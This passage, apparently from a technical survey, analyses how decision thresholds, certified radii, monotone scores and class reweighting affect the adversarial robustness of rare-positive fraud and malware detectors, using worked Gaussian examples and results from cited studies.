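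| Dataset | Clean AUC, cross-entropy | Clean AUC, pairwise | AUC under attack, cross-entropy | AUC under attack, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.431 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.620 | 0.631 | 0.265 | 0.397 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.931 |

The pairwise objective gives a higher AUC in every comparison. On CIFAR-100, however, both networks rank inputs worse than chance under attack, which is possible because the attacker lowers the positives' scores and raises the negatives' scores. A fraudster can change only the fraudulent inputs, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for fraud detection.

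AUC also does not show which class benefited. Hou and colleagues give some evidence on this from MNIST networks that had no adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.0002 with cross-entropy and from 0.990 to 0.391 with the pairwise objective. Plots of the scores show that the attack on the pairwise networks mainly raised the negatives' scores and had less effect on the positives. Hou and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that lies farther from the positives, which fits the idea that removing prevalence from the objective protects the rare class. But they don't report robust recall at any threshold, so the size of the benefit to a working detector is unknown.

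A detector with a high AUC under attack can also miss few or many of the positives, depending on the one threshold its operator uses. In the Gaussian example, AUC under attack is 0.983 regardless of the threshold, while robust recall is 93.3% at a threshold of 0, 63.7% at 1.149 and 48.7% at 1.532.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what operators need. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) uses it to evaluate detectors of malicious packages on PyPI, the public Python software repository. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24% when attackers disguised their code. The attack success rate was therefore at least about 75%.

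### Few positives in the test set

A large test set can contain very few positives. If a detector catches 64 of 100 positives under attack, the 95% confidence interval for its robust recall runs from 54% to 73%. If it catches 640 of 1,000, the interval runs from 61% to 67%. At 1% prevalence, a test set with 100 positives also has 9,900 negatives, which is enough to measure the negatives' robust accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty about the gap between the classes therefore comes from the positives.

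Zeng and colleagues keep a tenth of each dataset to save computing time and test on a fifth of that. The 2013 card payments include 492 frauds, so each test set has only about ten. If a detector caught eight of ten frauds under attack, the 95% interval for its robust recall would run from 44% to 97%. They repeat their experiments with three random seeds, but even if each seed selects different frauds, the three test sets contain only about 30 in total. The same procedure leaves around 410 frauds in their online payments data, so comparisons there are much more reliable.

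Image benchmarks can have the same weakness when the test set is also long-tailed. The percentages in *TAET* are consistent with test classes that shrink to 278 dogs and 100 trucks. On trucks, its method has a robust accuracy of 27% and the next best has 20%, a difference of seven images. The 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 19% to 37% and 13% to 29%. The evidence that its method is better is stronger over the five rarest classes together, where it classifies about 30% of 888 images correctly under attack and the next best method about 23%.

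Repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* gives the mean and standard deviation over several random seeds, which shows how much the results vary between training runs. If every run uses the same 100 trucks, the standard deviation does not show how much the results might vary with a different 100.

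Attack success rates are even less certain because their denominator includes only the detected positives. *More Is Never Less* describes its average of monthly success rates as too unstable where some detectors catch only a handful of malware samples a month. Cartella and colleagues' success rate of 13.6% against a production system came from 6 of 44 transactions, so the 95% interval is about 5% to 27%. The 0% in the selection example is also uncertain, because an attack that flips none of 60 detected positives could still have a true success rate as high as 6%.

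A tester who uses separate test sets needs about 170 positives in each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a detector with a robust recall of 63.7% and one with 48.7%. At 1% prevalence, that means about 17,000 inputs per test set. Testing both detectors on the same positives usually takes fewer. The tester can also add positives without adding negatives, because robust recall does not depend on prevalence, and then use the deployment prevalence in the formula for precision. This works only if the extra positives are typical of those the detector will face.

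### What a class-wise robustness report should state

A reader needs at least five things to interpret a claim that one class is more robust than another:

- **Prevalence.** The share of positives in the training data, the test data and deployment.
- **Threshold.** Its value, how the developer chose it, and the false-positive rate it gives on unaltered negatives.
- **Denominators.** The counts behind each rate. For the Gaussian detector on a test set of 100,000 inputs, these would be 1,000 positives, of which it detects 803 before the attack and 637 after it. Robust recall is 637/1,000 and the attack success rate is 166/803.
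- **Number of positives, with a confidence interval.** In the same example, the 95% interval for robust recall is about 61% to 67%.
- **The attack's target.** Which class the attacker changes, within what budget and norm, and whether the attack aims to cross the detector's real threshold, to cross 0.5 or to lower AUC.

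## What moving the threshold does

An operator can make the rare class more robust without retraining the detector by lowering the threshold. Every positive then lies farther inside the region the detector flags, while every negative either lies closer to that region or becomes a false alarm. The operator's gain is limited because the score itself doesn't change.

### Margin moves from one class to the other

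When the score is a weighted sum of the input features, an input's margin under an L2 budget is the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. Lowering the threshold by Δ therefore adds Δ/‖w‖ to the margin of every detected positive and subtracts the same amount from the margin of every negative.

Suppose ‖w‖ is 4 and the bank lowers its threshold by 1, which moves the boundary by 0.25. The margin of a fraud that scored 2 above the old threshold grows from 0.5 to 0.75, while the margin of an honest applicant who scored 3 below it shrinks from 0.75 to 0.5. Inputs that scored less than 1 below the old threshold change sides. The bank now catches a previously missed fraud that scored 0.6 below it, with a margin of 0.1, but an honest applicant with the same score becomes a false alarm.

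Lowering the threshold can therefore cancel the effect of an attack on the positives. In the model of Dobriban and colleagues, an attack of size ε reduces recall as much as raising the threshold by ε would, so lowering the threshold by ε restores that recall. In the Gaussian example, error-minimising training at 1% prevalence puts the threshold at 1.149, with a clean recall of 80.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.649 keeps recall at 80.3% under an attack of size 0.5, but raises false alarms from 81 to about 400 per 100,000 inputs.

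### Three thresholds in the Gaussian example

The table shows the results when the operator moves the threshold further, with the budget still at 0.5. The last two columns are for unperturbed inputs.

| Threshold | Robust recall | Robust accuracy, negatives | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 63.7% | 99.6% | 0.08% | 91% |
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 30% |
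| −0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 6.7% | 13% |

The negatives look more robust at any threshold above 0, and the positives look more robust at any threshold below 0. The data, the score and the attack are the same in every row. Which class appears less robust therefore depends partly on where the operator sets the threshold.

Lowering the threshold adds far more false alarms per extra positive once it passes 0. Going from 1.15 to 0 catches 296 more positives per 100,000 inputs under attack and adds 2,171 false alarms, or about seven for each extra positive. Going from 0 to −0.5 catches only 44 more and adds 4,362 false alarms, or about 99 for each. Most positives already score above this range, and the threshold is moving into the range where most negatives score.

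Where attackers change only the positives, the cost that matters is the ordinary false-positive rate, which rises steeply enough on its own.

The two classes have equal accuracy at a threshold of exactly 0 only because they have the same spread. If the positives' standard deviation were twice as large, clean accuracy would be equal at a threshold of −0.67 and robust accuracy at −0.5. At −0.67, clean accuracy would be 90.9% for both classes, but robust accuracy would be 86.1% for positives and 79.8% for negatives. The more spread-out class has fewer members just inside the boundary, so the attack flips fewer of them.

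*A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019) proves a general trade-off: under mild conditions, moving the boundaries of the most accurate classifier can make it less sensitive to manipulation, but only by reducing its accuracy. The result concerns overall accuracy. Moving the Gaussian threshold from 1.15 to 0 lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points but reduces precision by two thirds.

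### Uneven transfer in nonlinear detectors

Lowering the threshold by a small Δ moves each point of the decision boundary by about Δ divided by the slope of the score at that point, so the boundary moves less where the score is steeper. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so its whole boundary moves by the same distance.

When the threshold moves, a positive and a negative on opposite sides of the same stretch of boundary still gain and lose about the same amount of margin. The amounts differ when the two classes are mostly closest to different stretches. Suppose a detector has one field, x, and its score is the smaller of 10x and 12 − x. With a threshold of 2, it flags everything between 0.2 and 10. With a threshold of 1, it flags everything between 0.1 and 11. A fraud at x = 1 is closest to the lower edge, where the score is steep, and its margin grows from 0.8 to 0.9. An honest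 input at x = 12.5 is closest to the upper edge, where the score is shallow, and its margin shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5. The negative loses ten times as much as the positive gains. If the fraud were at 9 and the honest input at −1, the positive would gain ten times as much as the negative lost.

In a neural network, the average margin that positives gain from a lower threshold depends on how steep the score is along the part of the boundary they would cross, so the increase in the false-positive rate does not determine it. Decision trees are an extreme case because their score is constant within each region of the input space. Lowering the threshold changes nothing until the threshold passes a region's score, and then the detector flags that whole region at once.

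### What a threshold cannot fix

If attackers change only the positives, robust recall at a given threshold is the share of positives whose lowest score within the perturbation budget still exceeds that threshold. Moving the threshold does not change those lowest scores or the scores of the negatives. Suppose an attacker can push 30% of the positives below the score of the median negative. To catch more than 70% of positives under attack, the operator would have to flag more than half of the negatives.

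In the Gaussian example, setting the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate gives a robust recall of 88.0% when the class centres are at −2 and 2, and 20.4% when they are at −1 and 1. The operator of the second, weaker detector could reach 88.0% by lowering the threshold, but would then flag 37% of negatives. At 1% prevalence, about 2% of its alarms would then be real under attack, compared with 47% for the stronger detector.

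*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* describes a failure of this kind without any attack. Its detector learns from older labelled files and 500 recent ones. With fewer recent files, the threshold needed for a low false-positive rate came close to 1, the maximum score, and the detector flagged almost nothing. Evidently, some harmless files scored as high as nearly all the malware, so no threshold could separate them.

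### Certificates for the positives alone

Pfrommer and colleagues include the trade-off between the classes in their measure of robustness. They seek guarantees only for the class that attackers want to disguise, which they call the *sensitive class*. A *certificate* for a detected positive is a radius within which no perturbation can turn it into a negative. The certified radius never exceeds the true margin, whereas an estimate from an attack may.

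Pfrommer and colleagues' surface, from the opening section, gives the share of the sensitive class certified to at least a given radius at each threshold. They plot it against the difference in clean accuracy between the two classes instead of the threshold, since thresholds on different scores are not comparable.

Certificates are usually slow to compute or loose, so they design a detector for which a formula gives the radius directly. Its score is g(h(x)), where h is a simple *feature map* that rearranges or extends the fields, and g is a neural network whose output is a convex function of its inputs. Non-negative weights between the layers are enough to keep g convex, together with a suitable activation function. If t is the threshold, the certified radius of a detected positive x is

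r(x) = (g(h(x)) − t) / (K · S)

The numerator is how far the score lies above the threshold. S is the slope of g at h(x), and K is the largest factor by which h can stretch a change to the input. The formula closely resembles the margin of a linear detector, with the local slope in place of the fixed weights.

How S is measured depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose a positive scores 2 above the threshold, g has slopes of 3 and −4 in its two inputs, and h leaves the fields unchanged, so K is 1. For an L2 budget, S is the length of the slope vector, 5, and the radius is 0.4. For an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, S is the larger absolute slope, 4, and the radius is 0.5. For an L∞ budget, S is the sum of the absolute slopes, 7, and the radius is about 0.29.

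The proof uses the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangents. As an attacker moves away from x, the score cannot fall faster than the slope at x predicts, so it cannot reach the threshold before the certified radius. But the score can rise faster than the slope predicts. An attacker might therefore need a much smaller change than the slope suggests to turn a negative into a false alarm, and the formula gives no guarantee for negatives.

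Lowering the threshold t by Δ adds Δ/(K · S) to the certified radius of every positive already detected. In the example with an L2 budget, lowering the threshold by 1 raises the radius from 0.4 to 0.6, while another positive with a slope of 1 would gain 1. These unequal gains are the uneven transfer described above. They are exact for the certified radius, but that radius is only a lower bound on the true margin, which may grow by more or less.

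Convexity also restricts what the detector can learn. Without a feature map, the inputs it classifies as negative must form a convex set. For a single field, that set is one unbroken interval, so the detector could not flag only the values from 49 to 51, as the earlier example with varied negatives requires. Adding the distance from the average to the feature map solves this. If h(x) contains both x − 50 and |x − 50|, the score 1 − |x − 50| is a straight-line function of the second part. An input of 50.4 scores 0.6, and under the L∞ norm K is 1, so its certified radius is 0.6, exactly its distance from the edge at 51. The L2 formula uses K = √2 and gives 0.42, which is correct but looser because K accounts for changes in both parts of h(x), while the score uses only one.

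### Equal clean accuracy as a common yardstick

A detector that labels every input positive has an infinite certified radius for every positive, because no perturbation changes its output. It also misclassifies every negative. Any detector approaches this limit as its threshold falls. If researchers could choose thresholds freely, any of them could therefore claim larger certified radii than the others by flagging more inputs.

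Pfrommer and colleagues remove this freedom by setting each detector's threshold so that clean accuracy is the same in both classes. As the threshold falls, recall rises and accuracy on negatives declines, so the two curves meet. Comparing whole surfaces would be ideal, but it would take too much computing time with conventional certification methods.

Equal clean accuracy is a fair rule for comparing methods, but a poor guide to how a rare-positive detector would perform in use. In the Gaussian example, the rule puts the threshold at 0, where the false-positive rate is 2.3% and seven in ten alarms are false at 1% prevalence. For a weaker detector with 90% clean accuracy in each class, the false-positive rate would be 10%, twice what the bank in the opening example tolerates. The method with the larger radii at equal accuracy may not have the larger radii at a false-positive rate of 1%, because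 the surfaces can cross. The rule also does not make the classes equally robust, as the Gaussian example with unequal spreads showed.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their detector on Malimg, a collection of malware files converted to 512-by-512-pixel images in which each pixel represents one byte. The task was to recognise one malware family, Allaple.A. All the methods they compared had high clean accuracy, but the convex detector's certified L1 radii were about a hundred times as large as those from *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from the votes. An L1 radius of r means that an attacker can't hide the file from the detector by changing any r of its bytes, whatever the changes are.

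The formula also took about 0.003 seconds per file, compared with nearly two minutes for randomized smoothing. Part of the advantage in radius comes from using the L1 norm. Under an L1 budget, S is only the largest slope, which tends to be small in a large image because no single pixel matters much. Under L2 and L∞ budgets, the convex detector's radii were comparable to those of other methods but not the largest.

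These radii are weak evidence about evasion in practice. Pfrommer and colleagues call the malware result mainly illustrative, since trivially reordering a program can change many bytes. The dataset also contains only malware, so the test measures how well the detector distinguishes one family from others, not how often it would flag harmless files. Convexity can reduce accuracy too. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, their detector without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images, although they show that some convex detector could classify all of them correctly.

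### Scores that an attacker cannot lower

Some malware detectors protect the positives by changing the score instead of the threshold. They use a *monotone* score, which never falls when a program gains features. If an attacker can add content to a program but cannot remove what makes it malicious, the attacker cannot lower a malicious program's score. Robust recall then equals clean recall at every threshold, so the operator can get an unlimited margin without flagging everything. The only remaining vulnerability is that additions can raise a harmless program's score, which few attackers would want.

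Monotone detectors rank programs less accurately because harmless features can no longer count in a program's favour. *More Is Never Less* cites an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%, which its developers saw as a trade-off for security. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) characterises detectors with this kind of robustness guarantee as a preprocessing step followed by a monotone function. Its experiments also show a trade-off between robustness and detection.

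*More Is Never Less* proposes a way to avoid most of this loss. Many detectors add up the evidence from all of a program's features, so enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. Its detector, MalSets, represents each feature as a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all the lists. Adding features can raise these values but never lower them, and the final stage never lowers the score when the values rise, so added features cannot lower a program's score. Over a 30-month test on Android apps, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, and it had the highest F1 score under attack of all the detectors compared. This guarantee covers only attackers who add features, not those who can remove or disguise the malicious ones.

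### Malware detectors at fixed false-positive rates

Operators of malware detectors usually have to keep false alarms very rare, which limits how far they can lower the threshold. The Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark, run as a competition at a 2025 machine-learning security conference, counts a detector's detection rate under attack only if the detector flags fewer than 1% of harmless apps.

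*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning entry. The entry passes each app through several networks in a fixed order, and one of them makes the final decision. Training makes the networks represent apps differently, so a change that fools one is less likely to fool the next. Below the 1% limit, DeepTrust had the highest detection rate on unaltered malware and beat the next-best entry by up to 266% when attacks changed the apps' features. That margin is relative, so it could mean a rise from about 5% to 18% or from about 25% to 92%. The result is good evidence that the score can improve robustness at a fixed operating point, but an operator would also need to know how much malware still gets through.

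At the same 1% limit, the best detector of malicious Python packages in *One Detector Fits All* still caught 24% of disguised packages. The worst, an existing rule-based tool called GuardDog, caught 1%.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* gives the clearest view of the threshold's effect because it tests Windows malware detectors at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The detectors read files as images, and one attack changes pixel values within an L∞ budget. Without a defence, this attack succeeded 100% of the time at all three rates, even at the smaller budget of 2/255. Allowing four times as many false alarms brought no measurable benefit, as one would expect if small pixel changes caused very large changes in the score.

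The threshold did matter with some adversarial training. One version of the detector was trained on perturbed copies of recent files and unaltered older files. At the smaller budget, the attack success rate against it averaged 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. These averages cover different sets of malware, because the attack targeted only files that every detector in the comparison caught, and lowering the threshold adds files to that group. There were 623 such files in total at 0.5% and 2,152 at 2%. The added files were generally ones to which some detector had given lower scores, so the drop in attack success might well be larger for a fixed set of files.

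Better training still reduced attack success more than lowering the threshold did. When the developers also perturbed the older files in training, the attack success rate averaged 3.2% over the three operating points, compared with 28.6% when they left those files unaltered. Clean detection was nearly the same, at 66.6% and 68.4%. For the version trained with unaltered older files, raising the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2% only lowered the attack success rate to 18%. At 1% prevalence, that change would increase false alarms from 495 to 1,980 per 100,000 files.

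In the same experiments, one defence looks successful only if judged by attack success rate. A second attack, which alters working program files, had an average success rate of 12.9% against the undefended detector. The most heavily trained defence reduced this to 3.2%, but it detected only 31.3% of malware when there was no attack, compared with 70.3% for the undefended detector. Even if the attack succeeded three times as often across all the malware the undefended detector catches, that detector would still find about 43% of malware under attack, which is more than the defended detector's maximum of 31.3%.

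### Defences that also move the operating point

When researchers do not fix the false-positive rate, a defence can gain robustness partly by flagging more inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) compared Android defences on 11,583 malicious and 11,613 harmless apps. The table gives the attack success rate when the attacker can change up to ten features.

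| Detector | False-positive rate | Clean recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.1% | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial training with one attack (AT-rFGSM) | 6.5% | 98.9% | 51.4% |
| Adversarial training with several attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 9.6% | 99.2% | 23.3% |
| Adversarial training plus a detector of attacks (PAD-SMA) | 10.4% | 99.2% | 36.3% |
| Detector of attacks without adversarial training (ICNN) | 10.6% | 98.0% | 94.8% |

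Adversarial training made the detectors far harder to evade and raised clean recall, but it also doubled or tripled the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold would produce the same pattern, so some of the added robustness may come from a change in operating point.

A lower threshold probably doesn't explain all of the hardened detectors' apparent robustness. ICNN had the highest false-positive rate in the table but was as easy to evade as the undefended network. However, its extra false alarms come from a second detector that looks for signs of tampering, which is not quite the same as lowering a threshold. To settle the question, one would raise each hardened detector's threshold until it flagged 3.1% of harmless apps, the same rate as the undefended detector, and then repeat the attacks. The difference in false-positive rates would matter to an operator because, if 1% of apps were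 malicious, about 24% of the undefended detector's alarms would be real, compared with 9% for the detector trained on several attacks.

There is a similar ambiguity in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, by Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024). They used two Android datasets with about 10% malware, attacked 1,000 malicious apps that the detectors had caught, and measured each defence's improvement as a share of the maximum possible. If an undefended detector resists 40% of attacks and a hardened one resists 70%, the defence has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, or half.

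Shifting the threshold alone can greatly improve this measure, without any training. Moving the Gaussian threshold from 1.15 to −0.5 reduces the attack success rate on positives from 20.6% to 1.7%, a relative reduction of about 92%. The shift would show up in the F1 score, which would fall from 85% to 23% at 1% prevalence.

The F1 scores that Bostani and colleagues report support different explanations for different detectors. For a linear support vector machine, adversarial training with the largest budget in their main experiments lowered F1 from 86.1% to 72.6%. A shifted threshold could account for part of its added robustness, although a worse ranking of examples would also lower F1. For a neural network, one form of adversarial training left F1 at about 89% and gave a robust accuracy of 59.3% against one realistic attack and 48.4% against another. A sizable threshold shift would normally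 have changed F1, so the training must have improved how the network scores examples.

These studies provide little evidence about the effect of rarity. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used about one harmless app per malicious app, and Bostani and colleagues used about nine. The Windows study used roughly two or three harmless files per malicious file. Each study kept its ratio essentially fixed, so differences between their results could come from the data, the detectors or the attacks as easily as from prevalence.

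At a fixed false-positive rate, changing the ratio of harmless to malicious files in the test set would alter only precision. Whether changing the ratio in the training set affects detection under attack is an open question. To test this, a developer could train one detector with one harmless file per malicious file and another with 100, using the same malware for both, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless files. If both detectors then caught the same share of malware under attack, the imbalance would have shifted only the threshold, and the operator could undo its effect by adjusting that threshold. If the second detector caught less, the imbalance would also have made its scores less reliable under attack, and the developer would have to change the training.

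## What reweighting and resampling do

A developer can counter the rarity of positives during training, before setting a threshold. *Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each positive by a factor ρ, while *resampling* changes how many examples of each class the model trains on. When the classes overlap, both mainly move the threshold. When the model can fit every training example, the weights gradually lose their influence, but the number of examples in each class still matters.

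### A weight on positives shifts the threshold

Suppose the two normal classes of the Gaussian example have K negatives for each positive. Training with a weight of ρ on positives minimises

ρ · π · Φ(c − ‖μ‖) + (1 − π) · Φ(−c − ‖μ‖)

Raising the threshold c still removes false alarms and adds misses, but each miss now counts ρ times. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel:

ρ · φ(c − ‖μ‖) = K · φ(c + ‖μ‖)

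The ratio of the two bell curves at c is e^(2‖μ‖c), as before, so

c = ln(K/ρ) / (2‖μ‖)

Weighting positives by ρ replaces ln K with ln(K/ρ). Training with 99 negatives per positive and a weight of 10 therefore gives the same detector as unweighted training with 9.9 negatives per positive. When ρ = K, the threshold returns to 0, as it would be with equally common classes. This is the formula for unequal costs, with ρ in place of the cost of a miss.

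The table applies it to the Gaussian example, with 1% positives and a budget of 0.5.

| Weight on positives | Threshold | Robust recall | Robust accuracy, negatives | False-positive rate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 63.7% | 99.6% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 82.3% | 98.1% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | −0.58 | 98.1% | 82.2% | 7.8% |

An operator could reproduce every row by moving the unweighted detector's threshold, which transfers the same margin between the classes. If the bank sets the threshold to flag 5% of honest applicants, robust recall is 96.8% whatever weight the developer used.

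In adversarial training, the divisor becomes 2(‖μ‖ − ε), so a given weight moves the threshold further. At ρ = K, the threshold is still 0, so adversarial training no longer causes an extra shift. Robust recall rises from 48.7% to 93.3%, and robust accuracy on negatives falls from 99.9% to 93.3%.

Wang and colleagues state a similar result for d independent fields, each with variance σ² and an average of η for the common class and −η for the rare one. Their detector compares the sum of the fields with a threshold b. Their lemma gives b = ½ ln(ρ/K) · dσ²/η, but the factor d is an error. The proof takes the standard deviation of the sum to be dσ, when it is √d · σ. With the correct value, the same steps give

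b = ½ ln(ρ/K) · σ²/η

which agrees with the formula above. If the Gaussian example had 100 equally informative fields, the printed version would put the unweighted threshold about 115 from the midpoint instead of 1.15. The paper's theorems about separability survive the correction, though their proofs then require a larger imbalance.

### When the model fits every training example

These formulas assume that the classes overlap. When a network can fit its whole training set, class weights lose their effect as training continues, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments described earlier. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that a linear detector trained on separable data converges to the max-margin boundary for any bounded weights. It also proves a similar result for networks with a very weak penalty on large parameters.

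An example with one field shows why. Suppose 990 negatives are centred at −3 and 10 positives at 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest negative is at about 0.24 and the lowest positive at about 1.46, so a threshold between them makes no errors. Let the score be L(x − c), where L is its steepness. Late in training, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the threshold, so the nearest example of each class dominates. The total loss is then roughly

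e^(−L(c − 0.24)) + ρ · e^(−L(1.46 − c))

which is lowest at

c = 0.85 − ln ρ / (2L)

As in the Gaussian formula, the threshold depends on the logarithm of the weight. The Gaussian divisor 2‖μ‖ depends only on the data, but here L keeps growing because a steeper score always lowers the loss on examples the detector already gets right. With a weight of 99, the threshold is 0.39 when L is 5, 0.80 when L is 50 and 0.85 when L is 500.

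This can take a long time. Xu and colleagues' bound on the distance from the max-margin boundary shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Where the classes overlap, the weights also continue to determine the boundary's position.

The final threshold of 0.85 is still on the positives' side of the midpoint because 990 negatives usually include several far from their centre, while ten positives seldom include even one. The class sizes therefore still affect the boundary after the weights no longer do. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, robust recall is about 95.1% at this threshold, compared with 99.4% at the midpoint.

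### Conditions under which weights keep working

Weights can still help if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

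In that model, the delay comes from the order in which a network learns several distinctions. A fraud detector with two classes has only one distinction to learn, so the explanation does not apply directly. Its developer still faces the same practical problem, because the effect of a chosen weight depends on when training stops.

The training loss also matters. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading of weights to losses with an exponential tail, such as the usual cross-entropy. They propose a loss that falls off as a power of the distance. In the one-field example, if only the two nearest examples counted and the loss were one divided by the distance, the best threshold would satisfy

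(1.46 − c) / (c − 0.24) = √ρ

The threshold no longer depends on the steepness L. With a weight of 99, it stays at about 0.35 however long training continues, so the nearest positive has ten times the margin of the nearest negative.

The paper proves that, for a model with far more fields than examples, weighting by roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio makes the error on balanced test data approach zero as the dataset grows, while the max-margin boundary has an error of at least one in eight. In the paper's image experiments, the weighted version of this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The experiments did not include perturbed test images, so it is unknown whether the larger margins on rare training examples also protect new ones.

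Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They point out that the size of the weighting effect then depends on settings unrelated to class frequency, which is awkward for developers. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* found weighting effective against imbalance in traditional machine-learning models, but not in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10.

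### Why the right weight can exceed the imbalance ratio

Many systems fall between the Gaussian formula, which assumes unlimited data, and a network that fits everything. A common method is to take a large trained network and retrain only its last layer, which is a linear detector. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this case with the same two normal classes, squared loss, and n training examples with d fields each. They show that the two classes have equal error rates when the weight is

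ρ = K + (K − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where δ = d/n

With unlimited data, δ is zero and the balancing weight is K. With limited data, the weight is larger. Suppose the Gaussian example has 100 fields, with the centres still four standard deviations apart. The balancing weight is then about 99.5 with a million training inputs, and 197 with 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive.

The formula holds only if δ is less than 2π, which means the number of positives must exceed half the number of fields. With 50 or fewer positives in this example, no weight makes the two error rates equal, and the rate for positives is always higher. A developer who weights by the imbalance ratio and still sees a gap may need a larger weight, or may have too few positives for any weight to close it.

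Stromberg and colleagues found the same tendency when they retrained the last layer of an image network to recognise straight hair in photographs of celebrities. The best weight on the rarer class was larger when there were fewer training examples. Their results are for clean accuracy, but we can also calculate robust accuracy in the Gaussian model. With 100 positives and a weight of 197, both classes have a clean accuracy of 95.3% and a robust accuracy of 88.0%. With unlimited data, these figures rise to 97.7% and 93.3%. So the weight makes the two classes equally accurate, but it doesn't recover the accuracy lost because positives are scarce.

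### Cats, horses and adversarial training

Wang and colleagues tested reweighting under attack by training networks on 5,000 cat images and 50 horse images, with weights on the horses from 1 to 200. The attack budget was 8/255. Their approximate results for adversarial training were:

| Weight on horses | Clean accuracy, horses | Clean accuracy, cats | Robust accuracy, horses | Robust accuracy, cats |
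|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 150 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

After adversarial training, the added weight on horses lowered robust accuracy on cats by as much as it raised it on horses. The average over the two classes was 50% with and without the weight, the same as for a network that always predicts "cat". At a weight of 200, cats were less robust than horses. After ordinary training, larger weights improved clean accuracy on horses and only slightly reduced it on cats. Three other pairs (automobiles and trucks, birds and frogs, dogs and deer) showed the same contrast between adversarial and ordinary training.

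The two classes were about equally accurate at a weight of 150, which is above the imbalance ratio of 100. Stromberg and colleagues' formula predicts a weight above the ratio when positives are scarce, but these figures are too rough to test it.

Wang and colleagues attribute this contrast to the poor class separation in adversarially trained networks, described earlier. They prove that, when the imbalance is large enough, raising the rare class's weight to K lowers the common class's accuracy more if the classes are less separable. In the Gaussian example, raising the weight from 1 to 99 reduces clean accuracy on negatives by 0.1 points when ‖μ‖ is 3, by 2.2 points when it is 2, and by 15.8 points when it is 1.

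Poor separation would also make the weight hard to choose. If there are 100 negatives per positive and the attack leaves each class centre only 0.25 from the midpoint, a weight of 100 gives 60% robust accuracy on both classes. Halving the weight to 50 cuts robust recall to 13% and raises robust accuracy on negatives to 95%. If the attack left the centres 1.5 from the midpoint instead, halving the weight would reduce robust recall only from 93% to 90%.

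The theory shows that poor separation could produce the cat and horse results, but the evidence that it did is limited. The theorem concerns clean errors of linear detectors. The direct evidence about the networks is the plot of internal features described earlier, which shows only training images, and such plots preserve which points are neighbours better than they preserve distances. A stronger test would be to track robust accuracy on each class's training images and check whether the weights lose influence once the network classifies all the perturbed images correctly.

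### Reweighting with ten classes

Further experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does not always make networks sensitive to weights. They trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) with five common classes and five rare ones. Their weights follow a formula that allows for overlap between examples, and come to about 78 at an imbalance ratio of 100. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack.

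| Training data | All classes, unweighted | All classes, weighted | Rare classes, unweighted | Rare classes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | 37.0% | 41.3% | 14.2% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| SVHN, ratio 10 | 37.6% | 37.4% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| SVHN, ratio 100 | 29.6% | 29.5% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, reweighting lowered robust accuracy on the common classes by about 19 points at imbalance ratios of both 10 and 100. Robust accuracy on the rare classes rose by 28 points at a ratio of 10, where each rare class had 500 images, but by only 9 points at a ratio of 100, where each had 50. Reweighting therefore helped overall when the rare classes had enough images to learn from and hurt when they had too few.

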